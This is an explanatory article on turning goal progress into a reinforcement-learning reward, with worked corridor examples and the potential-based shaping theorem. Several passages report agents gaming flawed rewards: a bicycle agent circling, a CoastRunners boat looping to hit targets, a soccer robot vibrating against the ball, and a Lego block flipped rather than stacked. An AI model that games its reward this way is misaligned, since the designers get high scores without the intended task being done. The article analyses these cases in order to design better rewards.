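# Goal progress as a reward signal in reinforcement learning

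## Goals, rewards and progress

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. It gradually learns to choose actions that bring more reward over the long run, without being shown which actions are right. Engineers have trained robots, game-playing programs and language models this way.

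In many tasks, it is natural to give the reward at the end, when the robot has either folded the shirt or failed to, or the answer is either right or wrong. The agent then has no guidance along the way. The obvious remedy is to reward it for getting closer to the goal, but someone has to decide how to measure "closer", and an agent rewarded for being close may have little incentive to reach the goal.

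### States, policies and values

The usual formal setting for reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the environment is in a state s and the agent picks an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′, with probabilities that depend only on s and a, and the agent receives a reward r. A state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. The agent chooses actions according to a policy π, which gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run from a starting state to an ending.

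The agent's objective is the return, the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + γ³rₜ₊₃ + …

Here rₜ is the reward for the action at step t, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps in the future adds about 0.35 to the return, and one fifty steps away adds about 0.005. Discounting therefore makes a short route to a reward worth more than a long one. It also keeps the sum finite when an agent can collect rewards forever. A reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

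Two functions summarize what an agent can expect. The value function V gives the expected return from a state if the agent follows a given policy from there on. The action value Q gives the expected return if the agent first takes a particular action and only then follows the policy:

V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s]

Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a]

An optimal policy is one with the highest possible expected return. An agent that knew the action values of an optimal policy would not need to plan at all, since it could pick the action with the highest Q in each state. A large family of methods works by estimating these numbers. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, give the update rule of the best-known one, Q-learning, which corrects the estimate a little after every step:

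Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state, and α is the learning rate. The term in brackets is the difference between the estimate of the action's value based on the latest step and the agent's previous estimate.

Reward and value are easy to confuse, but the difference matters when progress is used as a signal. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues describe the reward function as what determines the problem the agent is trying to solve, and values as learned predictions of reward. They also point out that the source and meaning of a reward are irrelevant to the theory. The same algorithm runs whether the number comes from a thermometer, a human judge or a line of code. A designer can therefore add a reward for progress without changing the algorithm, but the algorithm will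 optimize that reward as written, even if it doesn't match what the designer intended.

Moerland and colleagues note that a goal can be expressed as a reward that is positive at the goal state and zero elsewhere. Such a reward is a task reward, which defines what the agent is meant to achieve.

### Why a reward at the goal teaches slowly

Suppose a task needs ten correct choices in a row, with four options each time. An agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts. Until the first success, every return is zero, so the agent can't learn which policies are better.

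After a success, an agent has to work out which of its actions deserve the credit. Marvin Minsky raised this credit assignment problem in 1961. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it as the problem of estimating, from experience, how much an action influenced an outcome. The Q-learning rule shows why this takes time. Suppose all value estimates start at zero and the agent stumbles on the goal after twenty steps. Only the last action led directly to a reward, so only its estimate rises. When the agent next takes the same route, the second-to-last action leads to a state with a positive estimate, so its estimate rises too. The information moves back one step per success, so the first action's estimate stays at zero until the twentieth success.

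Methods that spread a reward over many past actions at once are faster, but most of them give the most credit to the agent's latest actions. Pignatelli and colleagues describe how this fails when an early action is decisive and a long series of irrelevant ones follows. The irrelevant actions receive the credit because they are near the end.

The standard illustration is a room with a key, a locked door and a reward behind the door. The agent must first find the whole sequence by luck, which is an exploration problem. It must then connect the reward with picking up the key, which is a credit assignment problem. The survey notes that experimenters often struggle to tell which problem is holding an agent back. It also argues against the habit of treating "sparse" and "delayed" as synonyms. With a delayed reward, actions may affect the outcome all the time but the effect appears late, whereas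 with a sparse reward most actions make no difference and the few that do are hard to find.

Language models have made the credit problem larger. Developers often train them on a single reward per attempt, based on whether the final answer is correct. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 writes an average of about 23,000 tokens (word fragments, each of which counts as an action) per problem on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. A model that works as an agent, calling tools and reading the results, may take from 10 to more than 100 turns before it receives a reward. GRPO, a common training method, then assigns the same credit to every token of the attempt. In a failed attempt, a wrong tool call at turn 3 therefore gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of correct actions after it.

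More data will not always show which actions deserve credit. Zhang constructs a small case in which a hidden coin flip decides which of two actions the agent takes, and every recorded attempt succeeds. This record fits perfectly with a world in which the first action raises the average reward by a half compared with the second, and equally well with one in which it lowers the average reward by a half. Nobody can tell from the record alone whether the action deserves credit or blame without going back to the same situation and trying the alternative. Zhang's survey counts 56 methods for dividing up credit in language models, all published between January 2024 and July 2026, and the problem is still open. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) calls it a central challenge to turn a single final outcome into reliable credit for the actions before it, particularly for decisions far from the end.

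### Measuring how far along the agent is

Robots face the same difficulty, and researchers have wanted more informative feedback than a reward at the end of a task for decades. *Learning in Multi-Robot Systems* (Mataric, 1996) describes four wheeled robots that learned to collect pucks and two six-legged robots that learned to push a long box toward a light. Mataric gave them progress estimators, functions that provide positive or negative reinforcement based on measurable progress toward a specific goal, in addition to the reward for reaching it. According to Mataric, this reinforcement makes the learner less sensitive to occasional errors, discourages thrashing, and reduces the chance that a lucky success will reinforce a bad habit. She believed that such rewards would speed up learning in any domain, but two robot tasks are limited evidence for so broad a claim.

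A progress measure is a function Φ that assigns each state a number for how far along it is toward the goal, often 0 at the start and 1 at the goal. Sometimes the number is easy to calculate, such as the share of the distance that a robot has covered on its way to a charging station. Most tasks have no such simple measure. In *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain that progress is harder to estimate than success is to detect, because success is usually a yes-or-no judgment about the present moment, whereas progress requires an estimate of what the robot has already done, what is happening now and how much remains.

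The estimate also depends on the task. A robot holding a cup is nearly done if its task is to pick up the cup, but has barely started if its task is to wash it. The estimate can also depend on history, because a pot of soup looks the same before and after someone salts it. This isn't a problem in theory, where a state by definition includes everything that matters for the future. But a camera image may not include all of that information, so a progress measure based only on the image may have to give the same number to two different situations.

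One question about using Φ as a reward is whether it measures progress toward the goal. In the room with the key, distance to the door can mislead because the agent may have to walk away from the door to fetch the key. In chess, the number of pieces a player has captured usually rises on the way to a win, but a player can capture many pieces and still lose.

The other is what an agent will do once it is paid for Φ. A perfect measure does not settle this. Φ resembles a value function, in that both normally rise as the goal gets nearer, but a value function is a forecast that follows from the problem, whereas a reward is part of the problem. As soon as a designer pays for Φ, the agent has a new problem to solve, and the best policy for it may differ from the best policy for the old one. (Reward shaping, in the strict sense, is the study of which payments leave the best policy alone.)

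Zhang and colleagues insist on keeping these matters separate when judging evidence. A reward may improve a robot's policy without representing progress faithfully, since a crude signal that rises at the right moments could be enough to learn from. An accurate estimator may still be unsuitable for controlling a robot as it acts, because it could score well on recorded videos but fail in the strange situations a half-trained robot gets into.

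### Two neighbouring ideas

Progress is one of several evaluations that could serve as a reward. An appraisal is an evaluation of one way a situation matters to an agent, such as whether it is new, whether it helps or hinders the agent's goals, or whether the agent can cope with it. Appraisal theories in psychology hold that emotions result from patterns of appraisals, and some researchers have used appraisals to build rewards for artificial agents.

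Learning progress is a different signal from goal progress. It rewards an agent for improving its own predictions, and the reward is roughly the agent's earlier prediction error minus its present one. In *The Playground Experiment*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues built a curious robot on this principle, and it concentrated on situations that were neither too predictable nor too unpredictable. The reward has to be for improvement because, as *Modeling effects of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards* explains, an agent rewarded for surprise alone tends to get stuck on whatever is completely unpredictable. Static on a television screen would hold its attention indefinitely, though there is nothing in the static to learn. *Leveling up fun* treats learning progress as an intrinsic reward for video game players.

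Goal progress requires a goal, and the Φ of a state doesn't depend on how much the agent has learned. Learning progress requires no goal beyond better prediction, and the reward disappears as the predictions become good. A robot that can already predict everything in a building gets no more learning-progress reward there, even when it is one step from the exit. Moerland and colleagues classify signals like learning progress as intrinsic reward, which depends on the agent's history and its model of the world, as opposed to extrinsic reward, which depends on the content of what the agent observes. Singh and colleagues doubt that there is a sharp computational distinction between the two. Goal progress and learning progress can still be distinguished by whether the reward depends on how far the agent is from a specified goal.

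### A corridor

A reader can work out by hand what an agent will do in a small corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4. The agent starts in cell 2. At each step it moves one cell left, moves one cell right or stays where it is. Moves always succeed, except that a wall on the left of cell 0 keeps the agent in that cell if it tries to move left.

Cell 4 is the goal. The agent receives a task reward of 1 for entering it, and the episode then ends. Every other step has a task reward of 0. The discount factor is γ = 0.9.

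The progress measure is the cell number divided by 4:

| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 (goal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Φ | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |

This Φ measures progress correctly. It rises by a quarter with each step toward the goal and falls by the same amount with each step away, and the agent can observe everything it depends on. If the agent still fails to walk to cell 4, the cause must be how the designer turned Φ into a reward.

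## Ways to turn progress into a reward

Suppose a designer removes the task reward from the corridor and rewards the agent only for progress. Φ is still correct in every cell, but the designer has to choose a formula that turns it into a reward. Under two of five similar-looking formulas, the best policy never reaches the goal.

The table gives their returns for an agent that starts in cell 2 and either walks straight to the goal, steps back and forth between cells 3 and 2 forever, or moves to cell 3 and waits there forever. Here s is the cell the agent leaves, s′ is the cell it enters, and M is the highest Φ it has reached so far in the episode. The highest number in each row is the most that any policy can earn, and in the last row every policy earns the same.

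| Reward | Formula | Walk to the goal | Back and forth | Wait in cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Φ(s′) | 1.65 | 6.32 | 7.50 |
| Difference | Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | 0.475 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Difference, losses ignored | max(0, Φ(s′) − Φ(s)) | 0.475 | 1.32 | 0.25 |
| New best only | max(0, Φ(s′) − M) | 0.475 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Discounted difference, final Φ kept | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | 0.31 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
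| Discounted difference, final Φ set to 0 | γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

### Paying for position

The level reward pays Φ(s′) at every step, so the return is the discounted sum of the Φ of each state the agent enters:

Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …

An agent that walks to the goal collects 0.75 for cell 3 and 0.9 × 1 for cell 4, a total of 1.65, and then the episode ends. If it instead moves back and forth between cells 3 and 2 forever, it collects 0.75 and 0.5 in turn, for a discounted total of about 6.3. The best policy is to walk to cell 3, one cell short of the goal, and stay there, because collecting 0.75 at every step gives a discounted total of 0.75/(1 − 0.9) = 7.5.

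The agent stops in cell 3 because reaching the goal would end its rewards. Entering the goal gives a single reward of 1, while waiting forever gives a discounted total of 0.75/(1 − γ). The agent would enter the goal only if its discount factor γ were below 0.25.

The designer could fix this by letting the episode continue at the goal. An agent that can stay in cell 4 and collect 1 at every step earns 0.75 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.75, which is more than it can get anywhere else. Subtracting 1 from Φ also works in this corridor. Every cell except the goal then gives a negative reward, so the agent's return is −0.25 if it walks to the goal and −2.5 if it waits in cell 3.

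If an episode can end in failure, penalties can make failing better for the agent than reaching the goal. Suppose there is a pit to the left of cell 0, with a Φ of 0, and falling in ends the episode. With 1 subtracted from Φ, the agent gets a reward of −1 for falling in. Walking from cell 0 to the goal gives a discounted return of −(0.75 + 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 0.25), or about −1.4, so an agent in cell 0 does better to jump into the pit. Under a level reward, the constant subtracted from Φ can determine whether the agent tries to prolong the episode or end it, even though the constant carries no information about progress.

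### Paying for change

A difference reward avoids that weakness because any constant in Φ cancels. The agent earns 0.25 for each step toward the goal and loses 0.25 for each step away. Walking to the goal earns 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.475. Going back and forth earns only 0.13, since each loss offsets most of the gain before it.

Without discounting, the losses would take back exactly what the gains had paid. The return would be the final Φ minus the starting Φ, so a loop would earn nothing and every route to the goal would earn 0.5, however long it was. With discounting, a gain and the matching loss happen at different times and no longer cancel completely. Collecting the terms shows what is left over. For an episode of T steps through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the return is the sum of γᵗ[Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] over t = 0 to T − 1. The Φ of a state in the middle of the episode appears in this sum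 twice:

- When the agent enters the state, Φ(sₜ) counts positively, with weight γᵗ⁻¹.
- When the agent leaves it one step later, Φ(sₜ) counts negatively, with weight γᵗ.

Together these give (1 − γ)γᵗ⁻¹Φ(sₜ). The agent never enters the starting state and never leaves the final one, so each of those appears only once. The return is therefore

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ⁻¹Φ(sₜ) + γᵀ⁻¹Φ(s_T)

where the sum in the middle runs over t = 1 to T − 1. For the walk to the goal this gives −0.5 + 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.475, as before.

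For γ = 0.9, the middle term is a level reward scaled by 0.1. The last term has the same value as a level reward, also scaled by 0.1, that keeps giving the final Φ forever after the episode ends. A difference reward therefore ranks policies exactly as a level reward would if the agent could stay in its final state forever. Letting the agent stay is the fix that made the goal worth 9.75 in the corridor, and 0.1 × 9.75 − 0.5 is again 0.475.

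However, the leftover level reward can keep an agent from reaching the goal, because it favours routes on which Φ is high along the way and penalizes routes on which Φ dips. Suppose an agent stands in a dead end where Φ is 0.75. On the only route to the goal, Φ drops to 0 on the first step and stays there until the agent reaches the goal on the fourth step, where Φ is 1. This detour earns −0.75 + 0.9³ × 1, or about −0.02, whereas standing still earns 0, so the best policy is to stay in the dead end. If the detour were one step shorter, it would earn 0.06 and the agent would take it.

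Straight-line distance creates many such dead ends in a maze, because a place just across a wall from the goal scores well even when the way round is long. *Keeping Your Distance* reports that simple distance-to-goal rewards fail in maze navigation and in a construction task in the video game Minecraft, because learning settles into local optima, which are policies that no small change improves. According to *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt found in 2024 that agents in mazes did better with a reward based on the length of the shortest path than with one based on simple distance. A dead end is far from the goal by the shortest path, so its Φ is low and leaving it no longer lowers Φ.

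### Ignoring losses

A designer might prefer not to punish an agent for moving away from the goal, since some detours are necessary. The reward can then equal the increase in Φ when Φ rises and zero when it falls. The return is the discounted sum of all these increases, so an agent can earn reward repeatedly by losing progress and regaining it.

In the corridor, walking to the goal still earns 0.475. Stepping back and forth between cells 3 and 2 now earns 0.25 on every other step, which adds up to 0.25/(1 − 0.81), or about 1.3. The loop earns more than walking to the goal for any discount factor above about 0.62.

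In the best-known example, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), an agent learned to balance on a bicycle and then ride it to a goal, using a version of Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning. Randløv and Alstrøm first rewarded the agent for driving toward the goal but did not punish it for driving away (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Half of each lap brings the bicycle 40 to 100 metres closer to a distant goal and the other half takes it back the same distance, so the agent could be rewarded for the same progress on every lap.

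A signed difference would have prevented this. The penalty for riding away from the goal during half of each lap would have roughly cancelled the reward for riding toward it during the other half. Circling would therefore have produced almost no net reward, while riding to the goal would have been rewarded for the whole distance.

A large reward at the goal does not necessarily stop an agent from preferring to step back and forth forever. Klassen gives an example with no discounting, in which each step earns −1 and reaching the goal earns 100. Suppose a designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back earns −1, so the pair earns 1, and an agent that repeats it long enough will collect more than any goal reward. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each step back, the pair earns −2, the same as before the designer changed the rewards.

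Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, reproduced the bicycle problem in a controlled setting. Their agent started in the top left corner of a 20 × 20 grid and received a task reward in the bottom right corner. As advice, they added a reward of 1 whenever the agent chose to move right or down, with no penalty for moving left or up. An episode ended at the goal or after 10,000 steps, and they ran 50 trials of 100 episodes each. The agent got worse with practice because it learned to repeat a cycle of moves that earned the added reward, and it gradually stopped heading for the goal. An agent that received the same advice in a potential-based form learned much faster than one with no advice.

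The grid is a slightly harsher test than the bicycle because the extra reward depended on the chosen action, not the result, so the agent earned 1 even for pushing against the right-hand wall.

The same researchers also tried a task in which endless rewards did less harm. An agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart for as long as possible, and it received a small reward for moving the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. The agent could keep collecting this reward only by keeping the pole up, which was also its task. Even so, Harutyunyan and colleagues point out that perfect balance was no longer optimal, because an agent holding the pole perfectly upright would have earned no extra reward.

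### Paying only for a new best

Another option is to reward the agent only when Φ exceeds M, its highest value so far, by the amount of the increase. This avoids penalizing the agent for stepping back without rewarding it for repeated climbs. Without discounting, the return is the highest Φ the agent reaches minus Φ at the start. With discounting, the formula for the difference reward applies with M in place of Φ. In the corridor, walking to the goal gives a return of 0.475. Any loop between cells 3 and 2 gives 0.25, all from the first step.

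This reward also gets the agent out of the dead end. The agent receives no penalty when progress drops from 0.75 to 0, and reaching the goal on the fourth step gives a discounted reward of 0.9³ × 0.25, or about 0.18. Standing still gives 0, so the agent takes the detour.

The drawback is that the reward depends on history. Moving from cell 2 to cell 3 gives a reward of 0.25 the first time and nothing the second time, so the cell number alone is no longer a complete state. An agent that observes only its cell number will sometimes be rewarded for this move and sometimes not, and its value estimate will settle somewhere between the values for the two cases. Adding M to the state fixes this. Cell 2 then becomes two states, one for an agent that has already been to cell 3 and one for an agent that has not.

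Ignoring setbacks is also a mistake when they matter. If a robot lifts a cup most of the way to a shelf and then drops it, the robot keeps everything it earned for the lift when only new bests are rewarded, but loses that reward under a signed difference. A designer will lean toward paying for new bests if the agent needs to take detours, and toward the signed difference if it needs to hold on to what it has achieved.

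### Discounting the difference

The plain difference leaves a remainder because a gain and the matching loss have different weights. Multiplying the new state's Φ by γ corrects for this. The reward for a step becomes γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and the Φ of every state in the middle of the episode now appears twice with the same weight and opposite signs. Everything between the beginning and the end cancels:

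γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The return now depends only on the starting point, the final state and the length of the route. Walking to the goal gives a return of 0.81 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.31. If the agent never finishes, γᵀ shrinks toward zero and the return is −0.5, whatever the agent does. Standing still is now penalized, with a reward of −0.075 for each step in cell 3. The agent also no longer has an incentive to stay in the dead end, because staying there forever returns −0.75, while the four-step detour returns 0.9⁴ − 0.75, or about −0.09.

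Apart from the constant −Φ(s₀), this is the return of an agent whose only reward is γ times its final Φ, received when the episode ends. In the corridor, that reward is 0.9 for entering the goal. The formula turns the progress measure back into a task reward, but the agent gets part of its feedback on every step.

All this assumes that the final state keeps its Φ. If the designer sets it to zero, the last step, from cell 3 into the goal, has a reward of 0 − 0.75 = −0.75. The return is then 0.175 − 0.9 × 0.75 = −0.5, the same as for waiting or going in circles. Every policy earns −0.5, so the agent has no reason to prefer one to another.

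Such a signal is useless as the only reward, but its neutrality is an advantage when there is also a task reward. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that adding a reward of this form leaves the best policies unchanged.

### Progress estimators on real robots

Before anyone had proved that theorem, Matarić (1994), in *Interaction and Intelligent Behavior*, tried signed progress rewards on the puck-collecting robots. Matarić programmed grasping, dropping and obstacle avoidance in advance, along with four broader behaviours: wandering, moving away from other robots, going home and resting. Each robot only had to learn which of these four to use in each of 16 situations, defined by four yes-or-no conditions: whether it was carrying a puck, whether it was at home, whether another robot was near, and whether its internal clock showed night.

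Picking up a puck, dropping it at home and waking up at home each earned a reward, while dropping a puck or waking up anywhere else brought a penalty. Two progress estimators supplied feedback between these events.

The homing estimator started when a robot picked up a puck. It gave a positive reward when the robot got nearer to home, a negative one when it got farther away, and nothing when the distance stayed the same. The other estimator was active when another robot was close. It gave a positive reward if the distance between the two robots grew and a negative one if it shrank or stayed the same.

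The robot also used the estimators to stop any behaviour that made too little progress. It then chose another, starting with any it had not yet tried in that situation. Without such a rule, a robot could have wandered with a puck for a long time, since wandering would eventually have brought it home.

Matarić compared three set-ups, running 20 fifteen-minute trials of each. The score was the share of the 16 situations in which a robot had learned the right behaviour, according to a policy she had worked out by hand and tested against alternatives.

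| Rewards | Learning rule | Share of the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Delivering a puck home | Q-learning | At most 1/3 |
| All events | Sum of rewards | At least 1/2 |
| All events and both progress estimators | Sum of rewards | At least 2/3 |

The increase from one third to one half is hard to interpret because Matarić changed the rewards and the learning rule at the same time. The increase from one half to two thirds is more informative about progress because the learning rule stayed the same, but it still doesn't isolate the effect of the progress reward. The estimators also made robots stop unproductive behaviours, which alone could have helped them explore.

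How quickly the robots learned each behavior is consistent with the estimators having helped. The robots quickly learned what to do while carrying a puck, when the homing estimator was active, even though radio delays often made their position estimates wrong. They took longer to learn how to search for pucks, which had no estimator.

Matarić's homing reward was signed, but it was not a true difference reward. It depended on whether the distance to home had grown, shrunk or stayed the same, not on the size of the change. A robot that dashed away from home in one step and crept back in ten would collect one penalty and ten rewards, although it ended where it had started. Matarić does not report any robot doing this, and the learning rule makes it unlikely. The robots added up the rewards that each behaviour had received in each situation and picked the behaviour with the highest total. They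 did not estimate future rewards, so they could not learn to drive away in order to earn rewards on the way back. A flawed progress reward does the most damage to agents that look far ahead. In the corridor, too, an agent that ignores future rewards (γ = 0) walks from cell 3 into the goal even when the reward leaves out losses.

Balch's *Reward and Diversity in Multirobot Foraging* later tested a version of Matarić's scheme with Q-learning, which does take future rewards into account. Teams of one to eight simulated robots collected red and blue objects and took them to bins of the matching colour. Some robots received a reward only for their own deliveries. Others also received rewards for picking up an object and for moving toward the bin with it, and a penalty for moving away.

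The two kinds of team delivered about the same number of objects, and both did as well as the best team Balch had programmed by hand. The robots with progress rewards settled on a stable policy soonest. Rewarding deliveries alone worked much better in Balch's simulation than on Matarić's robots, perhaps because Balch's robots could practise for hundreds of trials, while each of Matarić's had 15 minutes. The task and the sensors also differed. Together, the two experiments suggest that progress rewards mainly saved time.

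### When the measure is at fault

A signed difference stops an agent from earning the same progress twice, but it doesn't fix a poor measure of progress. For example, *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) reports that a soccer-playing robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate, a story it credits to Ng and colleagues. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes the same behaviour as something an agent might learn.

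Vibrating makes sense if the robot gets a reward for each new contact and no penalty for losing contact. This is a difference reward with losses ignored, where Φ is 1 when the robot touches the ball and 0 otherwise. A signed difference would subtract the reward whenever the robot lost contact. With γ = 0.9, touching the ball and keeping contact would then earn 1, while vibrating would earn about 0.53. The robot would stop vibrating and stay in contact with the ball, but that wouldn't win soccer games either.

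The choice of Φ can matter more than the choice of formula, as the video game CoastRunners shows. Players are supposed to finish a boat race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none directly for advancing. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how OpenAI trained an agent on the score, assuming that it would reflect success in the race. The agent instead circled in a lagoon, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored 20 percent more on average than human players.

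Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, classify the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. Whether a signed difference would have helped depends on what it measures:

- **Targets hit so far:** This number never falls, so there are no losses to charge for. A signed difference would pay the same points as the game, and the boat would keep circling.
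- **Targets currently knocked over:** This number falls when targets reappear. The boat would lose as many points as it had gained, and circling would earn next to nothing.
- **Distance along the course:** A full circle brings the boat back to where it started, so its gains and losses would roughly cancel. Finishing the race would pay more.

Paying only once for each target would also have put a limit on what the lagoon was worth.

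Some failures involve no loop. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, which is a level reward with height as Φ. Instead of stacking the block, the agent turned it upside down. A signed difference would also have rewarded the flip, because the flip raises the bottom face and nothing lowers it afterwards.

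## Adding a progress reward without changing the best policy

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding a progress reward to the task reward does not change the best policy if the added reward is the discounted difference γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). This holds even if Φ, the measure of progress, is crude or wrong. Researchers call this method potential-based shaping and call Φ the potential. No formula can correct for a bad measure of progress if it is the agent's only reward.

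The theorem concerns the policy that training should eventually reach and doesn't cover how long training takes. A programmer can break the theorem's conditions by accident.

### The theorem and its proof

According to the theorem, adding the reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to every step of any task leaves its set of optimal policies unchanged. The proof, which Klassen sets out line by line, derives the optimal action values of the modified task from those of the original.

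Write Q* for the action values of an optimal policy in the original task. They satisfy the Bellman equation, in which the value of an action is the expected reward now plus the discounted value of the best action afterwards:

Q*(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

The maximum is over the next action a′. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[r − Φ(s) + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

Next, add γΦ(s′) inside the brackets and subtract it again. The subtracted copy can move inside the maximum, because Φ(s′) is the same for every a′:

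Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

The quantity on the left now also appears on the right, one step later. Call it Q̂:

Q̂(s, a) = E[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q̂(s′, a′)]

This is the Bellman equation of the copy, with the shaping reward included. It has only one solution when γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded, so Q̂ must give the copy's optimal action values. Each equals the old value minus Φ(s). Since Φ(s) doesn't depend on the action, the values of all actions in a state change by the same amount, and the best action stays the same.

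In a numerical example, the agent is in cell 3 of the corridor, next to the goal. Entering the goal gives a task reward of 1, and γ = 0.9. Φ is now 0 at the goal, as the theorem requires.

| Action in cell 3 | Optimal value, task reward only | Shaping reward for this step | Optimal value with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the goal | 1.00 | −0.75 | 0.25 |
| Stay | 0.90 | −0.075 | 0.15 |
| Go back to cell 2 | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.06 |

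Entering the goal has the lowest shaping reward of the three actions but is still the best one, because the value of every action has dropped by the same amount, 0.75, which is the Φ of cell 3.

The same subtraction works for the values of any fixed policy. If one policy beats another by 0.1 in the original task, its lead is also 0.1 in the copy, so a nearly optimal policy in the copy is equally close to optimal in the original. This matters because training rarely reaches the exact optimum. The guarantee also holds for agents that can't observe the full state. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* points out that the shaping rewards cancel along every path, whatever the agent could observe when choosing it.

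### What "necessary" means

Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them, potential-based shaping is the only reward change guaranteed to preserve the best policy without further assumptions about the task.

For any bonus that is not potential-based, we can build a task in which adding it changes the best policy. Let F(s, s′) be the bonus for moving from s to s′, and let e be a state that ends the episode. An agent in s could go straight to e and collect F(s, e), or go through s′ and collect F(s, s′) + γF(s′, e). If these amounts were equal for every s and s′, F would be potential-based, with Φ(s) = −F(s, e). Otherwise, they differ by some amount d > 0 for at least one pair of states. In a task where both routes exist and the route with the smaller bonus earns more task reward, but by less than d, adding F reverses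 the agent's choice.

For example, suppose the progress reward ignores losses, and Φ is 0.5 in s, 0.75 in s′ and 0 in e. The direct route from s to e earns no bonus, and the route through s′ earns 0.25. If the direct route is better for the task by 0.1, the agent now takes the route through s′ instead.

The proof depends on being free to invent the task, so a designer who knows the environment can safely use some rewards that aren't potential-based. For example, a penalty of 1 for standing still in cell 0 of the corridor isn't potential-based, but it is harmless because standing there is never useful. It would be harmful if the agent had to wait there for a door to open. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns against the common reading that every useful shaping reward must be potential-based. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation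 and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out all the reward changes that preserve a particular task's optimal policies.

Researchers have used this freedom to add curiosity bonuses without changing the best policy. One method from Forbes and colleagues, described by Bahrpeyma, subtracts each bonus later in the same episode, scaled up to offset discounting. The bonus can therefore guide exploration but adds nothing to the episode's total discounted reward. A 2025 method from the same group instead uses the agent's own value estimates to correct the bonus at each step, so that a worse action never looks better than a good one. In Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards, this method kept the benefit of the curiosity bonus, while the earlier potential-based corrections did no better than exploring without a bonus. However, the correction depends on the agent's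 estimates, and its guarantee assumes that training settles on a stable policy.

### The best progress measure

Every choice of Φ leaves the best policy unchanged, but some choices help learning more than others. The ideal choice is V*, the value function of an optimal policy. Klassen notes that with Φ = V*, every state in the shaped task has an optimal value of zero. The total reward for a step then averages zero if the action was optimal and less than zero otherwise.

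In the corridor, V* is about 0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 in cells 0 to 3. An agent in cell 2 gets a reward of 0 for moving right, −0.09 for staying and −0.17 for moving left. It can choose correctly at each step by comparing only the immediate rewards.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (Jeon, Heim and colleagues) describes an experiment by Westenbroek and colleagues (2022) in which an agent learned on robot hardware with a discount factor of zero, counting only immediate reward. A value function from simulation guided it. When that value function was too inaccurate, the agent had to look further ahead.

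Of course, anyone who knew V* would already have solved the task. The practical advice is to approximate it, which is what Ng, Harada and Russell did in their experiments. In the first, an agent had to cross an open square grid from one corner to the opposite one, at a cost of 1 per step and without discounting. Each attempted move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. They reasoned that a step toward the goal would make about 0.8 squares of progress on average, so the remaining cost was roughly the distance divided by 0.8:

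Φ₀(s) = −(horizontal + vertical distance to the goal) / 0.8

They tested this Φ₀ and also half of it, a deliberately poor estimate of the cost.

In the second experiment, the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal. Distance to the goal would have been useless here, so they counted subgoals. If n of the five subgoals are complete and the whole job takes about t steps, then

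Φ₀(s) = −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5

The 0.5 treats the agent as halfway to its next subgoal. For a 40-step task, Φ₀ starts at −36 and rises by 8 with each flag. The state has to include the number of flags collected, because the agent's progress at a given square depends on that number. The researchers also tried a more finely tuned estimate. Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, say these experiments showed faster learning, but add that nobody had explained which kinds of shaping speed up learning and which delay it.

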